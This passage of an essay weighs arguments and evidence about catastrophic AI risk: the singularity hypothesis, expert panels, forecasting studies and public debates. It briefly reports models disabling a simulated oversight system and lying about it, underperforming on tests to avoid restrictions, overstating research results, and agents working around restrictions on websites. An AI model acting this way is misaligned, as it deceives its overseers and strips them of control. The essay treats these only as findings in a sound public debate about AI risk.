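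The fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. Growth must therefore stop somewhere, but these limits don't show where. Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had already come close to the maximum. Walsh was more cautious, and saw no reason to put the limit either at the human level or far above it.

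The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly.

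That finding depends on the units. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold per decade. Walsh had warned that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure that grows exponentially. They should, but his evidence cannot settle the matter until someone justifies a scale.

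### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad examined the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers had hoped the commentators would. Chalmers had supported it with one comparison. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this example comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example shows how much design ability helped at one moment, but the dispute is about whether design ability would keep helping as much through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Both objections succeed, and they weaken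 the support for a thesis on which, as Chalmers said in 2012, his argument may largely depend.

In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving AI) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement). If AI does the work, optimisation power increases in proportion to its intelligence, and the outcome depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, r in the equation above is 1 and growth is exponential. Bostrom lets recalcitrance fall as intelligence rises, so that r is 2. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a preprint, considers recalcitrance that rises with intelligence, which makes growth linear. Its author accepts that this does not decisively refute an intelligence explosion.

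Bostrom appeals to Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance should fall. If the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, then each doubling must have required less effort for its size than the one before. Thorstad replies that the effort was nowhere near constant, because chip makers needed eighteen times as much research to keep the doublings coming. A doubling of transistors also doesn't mean a doubling of intelligence. With these corrections, the history counts against Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance should fall.

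Thorstad thinks Bostrom's other suggestions give too little reason to expect superintelligence. Training an AI on the whole Library of Congress or giving it faster hardware would certainly improve it, but wouldn't necessarily make it superintelligent. A single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but saying so restates the hope without giving a reason for it.

Thorstad has refuted the arguments for a high r more convincingly than he has shown that r is low. Progress in chips may be a poor guide to progress in AI software, because a researcher can test a software idea without building a factory.

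In a footnote to the paper, Thorstad thanks an anonymous referee for pressing him to deal with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as it gets more data, parameters and computing power. He answers that these laws describe diminishing returns, but without the referee he might have left out a body of evidence that many of his opponents rely on. He also changed his description of the growth assumptions from "implausible" in the abstract of a 2022 working paper to "undersupported" in the journal. This turned a claim about the future of AI into one about the quality of other people's arguments, which is what his paper examines. Nothing shows who prompted the change. Thorstad still writes in the published version that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is more than his five reasons establish.

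### Replies to Thorstad

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered recent critics of the hypothesis in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version, much like the one Thorstad attacks, from a weak version with a shorter or less extreme burst of progress. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, citing evidence that its growth assumptions are plausible for machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, treating the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

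Neither reply seems to have passed peer review at a journal so far. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson shared theirs on a forum as a draft meant for a journal. A reader there noticed that they had given the lower end of one estimated range for the returns to software research as 0.082, when the source had 0.82, and Kirk-Giannini agreed to correct it. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, is compatible with either slowing or explosive growth, because the threshold between the two in their model, as in the table above, is 1.

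The same reader questioned whether a thousand copies of one AI researcher would be as productive as a thousand different researchers, since the copies would share every blind spot. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could retrain in different subjects, and that a company that keeps hiring people also has to settle for less talented ones. They disagree about λ, which nobody has yet measured for AI.

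In a footnote, Thorstad separates the strong claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims about growth, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. The two sides are therefore closer on the weaker claims than their papers' titles suggest. Unlike Thorstad, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson still take the strong claim seriously. It remains an open question how dangerous a moderate acceleration would be.

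Ord considers self-improving AI potentially extremely dangerous, but finds the most explosive growth harder to achieve than recent models imply, because of a neglected factor, the time it takes to build each new system. Suppose that every system is twice as capable as the one before. If the first takes a year to build, the second six months, the third three months and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If no system can take less than three months, there are at most four doublings a year and growth never becomes infinite. Even at that rate, capability would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years, and there would be three months to test each system before the next one arrived.

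### AI research by AI in 2026

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint from December 2025, dismisses the intelligence explosion more flatly than Thorstad does. It states that no system has ever improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way without people, and that experiments designed to produce such improvement yield modest gains and then level off. This may well be an accurate description of the record up to then, but it is a weak forecast, because AI had hardly begun to do AI research, and even the explosive curve in the table looks unremarkable in its first years.

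AI now does a good deal of that research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

You would expect such unevenness from Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If AI did 46% of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the laboratory would finish less than twice as fast. But AI's share doubled in seven months, and the maximum speedup rises steeply as people's share shrinks, reaching ten times when AI does 90% of the work and a hundred times when it does 99%.

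Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to testing Walsh's distinction between doing tasks and improving learning itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

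These findings support the sceptics about the state of AI in 2026 but provide little evidence about r. AI is rapidly taking over the execution of research but is still much worse than good researchers at inventing methods that would improve its successors. The proofs of that autumn show that AI can be inventive in mathematics, so there is no obvious reason to expect the gap to last. Estimating r would require measuring how much each gain in capability speeds up the next, over several generations of models.

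### Two notions of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the logic of the risk argument rather than its assumptions about growth rates. Their 2022 paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio* is the one that Swoboda and colleagues named as an exception to the lack of rigorous criticism. They find two main premises in the standard argument. One is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and the other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

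Müller and Cannon think that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the argument's two premises. To outwit humanity, a machine needs general intelligence, the broad kind that lets people question what they are doing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes, and they argue that using the same meaning in both premises makes at least one of them false.

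Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, published a reply to Müller and Cannon as a preprint in 2021, when their paper was already online. He concluded that the standard argument survives. One natural answer to Müller and Cannon is that being able to question a goal gives you no reason to drop it. Parents can ask whether they should love their children, but they rarely decide to stop. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could likewise consider changing that goal, but it would predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

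Müller and Cannon could respond that a truly intelligent reasoner would not judge every goal by the one it currently has. Moral philosophers have long disputed this, and it is a poor foundation for public safety. Müller and Cannon don't ask anyone to rely on it, and they add that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage.

### Cautious papers and confident interviews

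The critics in this section reach milder conclusions than most public dismissals. Walsh calls a singularity improbable but still urges readers to start planning for AI's effects on work and war. Thorstad says nobody should place much confidence in the hypothesis. Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, was more dismissive in 2008, saying there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, and LeCun has expressed "zero concerns".

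Referees may account for some of the difference in caution, since they changed Thorstad's treatment of scaling laws. Cautious people may also be more likely to write for journals. But journal papers are not always cautious. Bundy's title is as unqualified as anything from an interview, and referees let van Rooij and colleagues call human-level AI intractable.

None of these papers would justify telling the public that catastrophic AI risk is negligible. Thorstad did not argue that it is, so a speaker could not accurately cite him for that claim.

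### The risk arguments that remain

If the singularity hypothesis is false, the best-known argument for existential risk is much weaker. Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one system to race so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Slower growth would give rival systems time to appear and people time to react. LeCun's plan to correct a machine's objective whenever bad effects emerge would also be more realistic, as would the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues described.

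Other arguments for catastrophic risk do not depend on an intelligence explosion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat the danger of power-seeking AI as a separate argument. Turner's theorems about avoiding shutdown do not involve growth rates. Chalmers's fallback argument also still holds, because many fast copies of a system slightly better than people could be formidable without improving themselves. People could also use AI to make weapons without an intelligence explosion.

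Thorstad welcomes arguments for existential risk that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, but says their proponents must do three things. They must explain how AI could come to dominate the world if it develops slowly enough for others to compete. They must show that less powerful machines could cause an existential catastrophe through ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion. They must also show why people should act now, when safety work on today's systems may be useless for later ones.

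The third hurdle is lower than it was when he wrote. AI agents now do hours of research on their own, and some have worked around their restrictions on real websites, so researchers can study failures of control in working systems. The first hurdle is still high, but people would not necessarily stay in charge if several AI systems competed with one another.

The second hurdle is the most demanding. Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe, so anyone arguing for existential risk from AI has to describe something worse than nuclear war. But this hurdle doesn't apply to catastrophes that humanity would survive.

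## Expert panels and structured debates that include sceptics

Thorstad, like Müller and Cannon, examined particular arguments for catastrophic risk. Assessing the whole case requires combining dozens of such papers. Few politicians have time to do this, so expert panels do it for them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Hassabis cited as a model for AI, has assessed climate research since 1988. AI now has two such panels. Yoshua Bengio, who argued with LeCun on Facebook in 2019, chairs one and co-chairs the other.

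### Who writes and checks the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 backed an international review of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. He published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first report that give the chair most of the power. He appoints the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and has the final say on the wording. Each country at the summit nominates one member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. He must include experts "across a breadth of views" and explain where and why they disagree. Sources do not all have to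 be peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast.

Outside specialists read early drafts of the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The advisory panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, then commented on a full draft. The report says the team considered this feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate". The reviewers could therefore criticise the draft but could not insist on changes, whereas a journal's editor can enforce its referees' requests. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' answers, so outsiders can see whether a critic got a proper reply, but Bengio's report lists the reviewers without their comments.

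Only one panel member put a dissent on record in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Seoighe, a senior official at Ireland's research funding agency, said he had acted as a conduit to the country's AI experts (Silicon Republic, *‘The stakes are high’*, 2025). His objection is fair, but it concerns the report's presentation rather than its findings about the danger.

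The 2026 edition has no section for differing views, although its introduction says that contributors "differ on some points". Governments also do not necessarily nominate people who would dissent on scientific grounds. Many of the members on the UK government's July 2025 list were officials, and the American member was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The United States then declined to back the 2026 edition.

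### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it impossible or extremely costly. They name three conditions for it: the systems have the ability to undermine human control, they have a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. This division is helpful because a sceptic can say which condition will not be met. In his essay with Zador, for example, LeCun denied the tendency, while his later replies to Russell were mostly about safeguards.

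The report contains evidence for both sides. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and gave false answers when confronted about it. In others, models scored lower than usual on tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. These results count against the idea that AI will never work against its overseers unless someone builds in a desire for power. But the researchers created situations that invited this behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

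The evidence on ability was more reassuring. Agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, partly because they failed the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They considered only evidence published before December 2025, which excluded the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

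The report covers the disagreement itself only briefly. Experts differ on whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Those who find them implausible think either that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report therefore treats loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. The previous edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a similar range of opinion, from implausible to likely.

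The report describes the debate accurately, and its description rules out any claim that the experts agree there is nothing to worry about. But it does not assess which side has the better arguments. The IPCC attaches defined probabilities to many of its findings, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. This report has no similar scale, so a politician who thinks the chance of losing control of AI is one in a million and one who thinks it is one in five could both cite it in support. Bengio and colleagues may be right that the evidence is too limited to give a probability, but they could still have examined the sceptics' reasons one by one, for instance by asking how often monitoring has caught dangerous behaviour so far.

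### Sceptics among the contributors

Some well-known sceptics did take part. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was a senior adviser in 2024 and 2026, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor joined the 2026 writing group. In 2025 the two published an essay arguing that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and that people can control it by fairly ordinary means. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer Grace's survey because he objected to its questions, was also a senior adviser to both editions.

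LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Ng, Jordan and Etzioni are not among the writers, advisers or named reviewers of the 2026 edition. They may have declined an invitation or never received one. Hinton and Russell were senior advisers, and Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the defence of the singularity hypothesis, was a writer. The report does include people who disagree, but not those who made the best-known public dismissals.

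Readers also learn little about what a person argued from seeing their name on the list. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it, including the chair. Readers therefore cannot tell how much Narayanan influenced the wording, if at all.

The references are more revealing. Bengio and colleagues cite four works for the view that catastrophic outcomes are implausible:

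| Work cited for the sceptical view | What it is |
|---|---|
| Westerstrand and colleagues | An analysis of the language in which people discuss existential risk |
| Jecker and colleagues | The ethics article arguing that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | A survey of sceptical arguments by authors who take the risk seriously |
| Swoboda and colleagues | The paper that rebuilds three sceptical arguments and finds them weak |

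Two of the four therefore describe the sceptics' case without making it, and one of those mostly argues against it. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, co-wrote that paper. The sceptics' best refereed work would have served readers better, though surveys and reconstructions are reasonable sources for a list of arguments. Neither Thorstad's paper nor Müller and Cannon's is among the four. Prominent sceptics are partly to blame, because they have published so little that a panel could cite.

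### The United Nations panel

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, published a paper on how the world should organise such assessments. It credited the British-led project with achieving a lot in a short time, but argued that no single body could do the whole job. It recommended a broad United Nations process alongside a narrower report, led by independent scientists, on advanced AI. Roughly this arrangement now exists.

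The UN General Assembly created its own panel in 2025. According to UNRIC's *AI explained* (2026), its forty members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, unlike the nominees on Bengio's advisory panel, who represent their governments. The Secretary-General recommends candidates and the General Assembly appoints them. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

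The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the accompanying press release (United Nations, 2026), the experts warned that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities. This contradicts people who expect control to be easy, but such a gap could lead to anything from more fraud to a catastrophe. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

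Some critics so far think the panel attributes too much independence to machines. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the report treats language models as independent operators when they are products, and so hides the companies that make them. If everyone on the panel shares that picture of AI, Longino's warning about shared assumptions applies. The point about responsibility is also compatible with a large danger, since a company can be responsible for a product that is very hard to stop.

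Bengio's two roles raise a similar problem, because he was a party to the dispute with LeCun long before he had the final say on how an international report would describe it. He is a leading scientist, and the 2026 report is noticeably more restrained than his own warnings. But a co-chair from the sceptical side would have made the report harder to dismiss and given sceptics less reason to stay away.

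### The adversarial collaboration

Panels record disagreements but don't usually make the two sides work out why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together to find the source of their disagreement and what evidence would settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024.

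The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in the summer of 2022 in which AI experts and "superforecasters" estimated the risk from various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually well, typically over months or a few years. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. Months of discussion did not close the gap, so the institute recruited a smaller group of 22 participants to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes what happened in that group.

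| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 experts on AI or existential risk | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |

These figures are medians, and existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Participants read each other's best arguments, discussed them in writing and on calls, and proposed questions that might explain the gap. Each group's estimate moved by about a fifth of its original value. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times theirs at the end.

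### The questions that divided them

The institute looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. It wanted questions that would be answered by 2030 rather than 2100. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no".

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

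An example with invented figures shows why one answer can settle so little. Suppose the groups hold these views:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 40% | 29% | 14% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The last column is calculated from the others; for the concerned group, 0.4 × 29% + 0.6 × 14% = 20%. If the answer turns out to be "no", the gap between the groups shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 14. If it is "yes", the sceptics' estimate rises more than eightfold, but the gap grows to 28 points because the concerned group's estimate rises by more points.

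The wording of a crux also matters, because two people who agree about the technology could give very different answers if they read the question differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what would count as avoiding shutdown. It might mean only that spare copies start up when one is switched off, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

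The institute found little sign that the disagreement came from misunderstanding or lack of effort. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. Different predictions about the next few years explained only a small part of their disagreement about the risk. The larger part came from what they expected later in the century and how they judged unfamiliar risks. The sceptics stressed how rarely anything comes close to wiping out a species as numerous and adaptable as ours, and expected people to respond as problems appeared. The concerned group thought creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous enough by itself to put the burden of proof on those who called it safe.

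The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, a result that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon a disaster would happen and how severe it would be.

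The study's 22 participants are too few to represent anyone else, and the concerned experts came largely through referrals from the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Outsiders can check much of the work because the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and the participants' forecasts under aliases. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

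### Why the sceptics were mostly forecasters

The institute invited superforecasters as the sceptics because it wanted to explain why they had given lower estimates than experts in the tournament. It was not investigating why LeCun disagrees with Bengio.

Superforecasters have an advantage over prominent researchers because their predictions have been scored. They are used to putting numbers on their beliefs and revising those numbers when the evidence changes. But a good record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to a technology that does not exist yet. Most of them also lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a particular safety design would work. LeCun's case depends on that kind of judgement, so the study did not test it.

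LeCun also cannot cite these sceptics to support having "zero concerns". A 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe is 12,000 times Price's airline standard and slightly more than the one-in-a-thousand risk that Bengio, in the Facebook thread, guessed LeCun and Zador would accept. Someone could reasonably conclude that a risk of this size deserves less attention than pandemics or nuclear war, but only after comparing it with those risks.

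A similar study with machine learning researchers on both sides would be cheap by the standards of the AI industry. LeCun and Bengio, for example, could agree on what counts as a failed safeguard, estimate how often the next generation of systems will produce one, and compare their estimates with the results. The median participant in the first study spent between one and two working weeks on it. That is a lot of time for a busy scientist, but it is reasonable to ask it of someone whose reassurances reach millions of people.

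### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio debated each other in Toronto on 22 June 2023 at one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead that year's call for a pause in AI development, argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, who won because the winner is the side that gains votes. Nearly two-thirds of the audience still voted against them. Another Munk Debates page (2023) states that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the swing is a net figure and doesn't show how many people switched. The result would have been the same if 20% of the audience had switched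 to LeCun's side and 17% had switched away from it.

The motion also sets no threshold for how likely a threat has to be, so votes on it don't capture the disagreement that the adversarial collaboration measured. A superforecaster who put the risk at 0.12% could vote for the motion on the grounds that the risk is real, or against it on the grounds that the risk is small.

The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, interviewed the debaters before they went on stage. LeCun compared AI safety to making jet engines reliable, and said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had invented the design. He was confident that people would not build such AI if it turned out to be unsafe, and cited Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets, as a technology that people had abandoned because of its dangers.

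A referee could have asked about LeCun's example of Orion, a proposed spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned such explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The example shows that people can give up a promising technology, but it took an agreement between governments, and LeCun was offering it as a reason to trust engineers. Jet engines became safe over decades in which some of them failed and killed people. Tegmark worries that a failure with superintelligent AI might leave nobody to learn from it.

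In a 2023 interview, LeCun also said that early systems would be "in the sandbox" and that people could turn them off. In a 2026 interview, he explained the misbehaviour of AI agents by saying that the sandboxes had leaked. Both answers sounded reasonable, but no one was responsible for comparing them.

At the end of the interview, he called large language models "intrinsically unsafe" and said he did not believe they would reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger. He expected more controllable systems to replace them within five years. He said he had a possible design for safe AI, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works," and then added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

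LeCun's reassurance therefore depends on a new kind of AI arriving in time and working as he hopes. In late 2026 the leading AI companies were still building their agents on language models. Bengio could have accepted LeCun's conditions and still been worried, because he might have thought them less likely to be met. LeCun never told the Toronto audience how likely he thought they were, and the vote did not require him to.

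## Whether it is fair to ask for formal review

LeCun might reasonably ask why he owes the public more than an honest answer to an interviewer's question. Scientists comment on all sorts of subjects, and nobody expects them to consult referees first. The case for expecting more here is a short argument:

1. If speakers want a confident claim to guide people who cannot check it, the claim should first have survived criticism in a recognised venue.
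2. Most public dismissals of catastrophic AI risk have not faced such criticism.
3. Those dismissals therefore do not earn deference on that ground.

To defer is to believe a claim because of who makes it. You can check Russell's argument about the coffee robot by redoing the algebra, but you have to defer to LeCun about whether engineers will put adequate safeguards into machines that do not exist yet. Such a dismissal could still be true, and its author could earn trust in another way, for instance through a record of accurate forecasts.

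The second premise uses "most" because there are exceptions, such as the papers by Thorstad and by Müller and Cannon, though these claim less than the public dismissals do. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* includes LeCun and Zador's essay, an online debate, a podcast interview, and a talk that also appeared as a blog post. Sceptics have better objections to the first premise than to the second.

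### The burden of proof

People who assert a danger normally have to show that it exists, and journals don't review the claim that aliens will not invade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton sceptics who contributed to Bengio's 2026 report, use this comparison in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. If they predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. They want governments to ask for evidence from anyone who estimates the probability of extinction by AI.

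A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Forecasters can use both for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

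You can't tell whom to trust from a good forecasting record either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule and with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is the worse forecaster. The two disagree on only one forecast in a hundred, and only slightly. The other forecaster's average lead is less than a ten-thousandth of a point, while luck typically moves a single score by about a third of a point.

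Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". They argue that governments that restrict people's freedom because of a high risk estimate must be able to explain that estimate to the public, and that so far nobody can.

This is a good reason to distrust a confident 10%, but also a confident zero, which has no past cases or theory behind it either. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and a reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of scoring is an even stronger objection to a zero than to a high estimate, because under the rule in their example, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty that no later success can offset.

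Denials of an alien invasion don't need formal review because astronomers don't dispute them and no company is working on anything that would cause one. Companies are building AI, however, and 38% of the researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They may be wrong, but someone who contradicts that many colleagues cannot treat the matter as obvious.

The stakes also matter. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that we should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that many arguments for not worrying are intuitions held by people who feel certain. He accepts that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk and that expert polls alone cannot drive policy, though he thinks the polls are an important signal.

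Bengio's standard could be impossible to meet. He complains that people who tell him not to worry cannot offer a reliable method of controlling even current AI, let alone superintelligence. But someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away has no reason to have one. They would have to defend their forecast instead, and Bengio replies that nobody can honestly be sure of it.

Scientists consider asteroid impacts worth studying even though the risk is small. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) notes that many models predict one impact large enough to threaten civilisation every 500,000 years or more, though some allow for one every 100,000 years. The chance is therefore about 0.02% to 0.1% per century. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI is higher, at 0.38%, but it is a guess, whereas the asteroid figures come from evidence. The comparison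 therefore justifies research more easily than it justifies a ban.

What a speaker has to prove therefore depends on what the claim asks of other people:

| Claim | What it asks of others | What the speaker owes them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably destroy us unless governments stop it | Give up a valuable technology | A defended estimate, and evidence that stopping would help |
| The danger is plausible enough to study | Pay for research and testing | A coherent scenario that critics have not refuted |
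| Nobody has shown that the danger is large | Wait for better evidence | Answers to the main published arguments |
| The danger is negligible | Drop precautions against it | Evidence against every main scenario, or a defended estimate near zero |

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the last row. They treat freedom to develop AI as the default, so only people who want to restrict it have to justify themselves. But the default varies by field. A government that wants to ban a book has to justify the ban, whereas a company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show that it is safe. Bengio mentions thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects before regulators demanded such evidence. Whichever default is right for AI, someone who advises a government not to regulate it because the risk is negligible is still estimating that risk and asking people to live with the consequences.

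### Unreviewed arguments for the risk

Sceptics can also complain that most of the case for catastrophe has never been peer reviewed. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the AI safety community relies on practices such as forecasting, where the wider scientific community relies on peer review. This is a fair criticism, though their essay was not peer reviewed either.

Bareis and colleagues repeat an older finding that unreviewed publications dominate the debate. It comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy, who were both worried about AI risk. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Neither had an obvious motive to make the case for risk look less scholarly than it was.

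Bareis and colleagues then examined the peer-reviewed literature. They found 233 records in the indexes Scopus and Web of Science, 45 of which were duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110, then dropped 29 more after reading the full papers. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81.

Some of the papers Bareis and colleagues examined make bold claims. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality, and a third divides the future into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money or politics that such AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues also argue that numerical estimates make speculation look precise, a complaint similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

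Their review also has weaknesses. It mostly describes how common these faults are with words like "many" and "widespread", so a reader cannot tell whether 20 of the papers make unsupported claims or 70. It also includes only papers that deal mainly with existential risk. This probably excludes much of the technical work on single steps of the argument, such as Turner's theorems about shutdown, where you would expect the most careful support.

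Their conclusion also goes further than their evidence. They write that these futures cannot be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible. They call these futures speculative "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, and say that policymakers need not give them priority. Finding that 81 papers defend a claim badly is a reason to stop relying on those papers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the claim is plausible, because someone else might defend it better.

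Even so, the review is the kind of criticism that public dismissals lack. Bareis and colleagues state their search terms, explain how they chose the papers and have put the full list online, so someone who thinks the risk is real can look for papers the team misread or missed.

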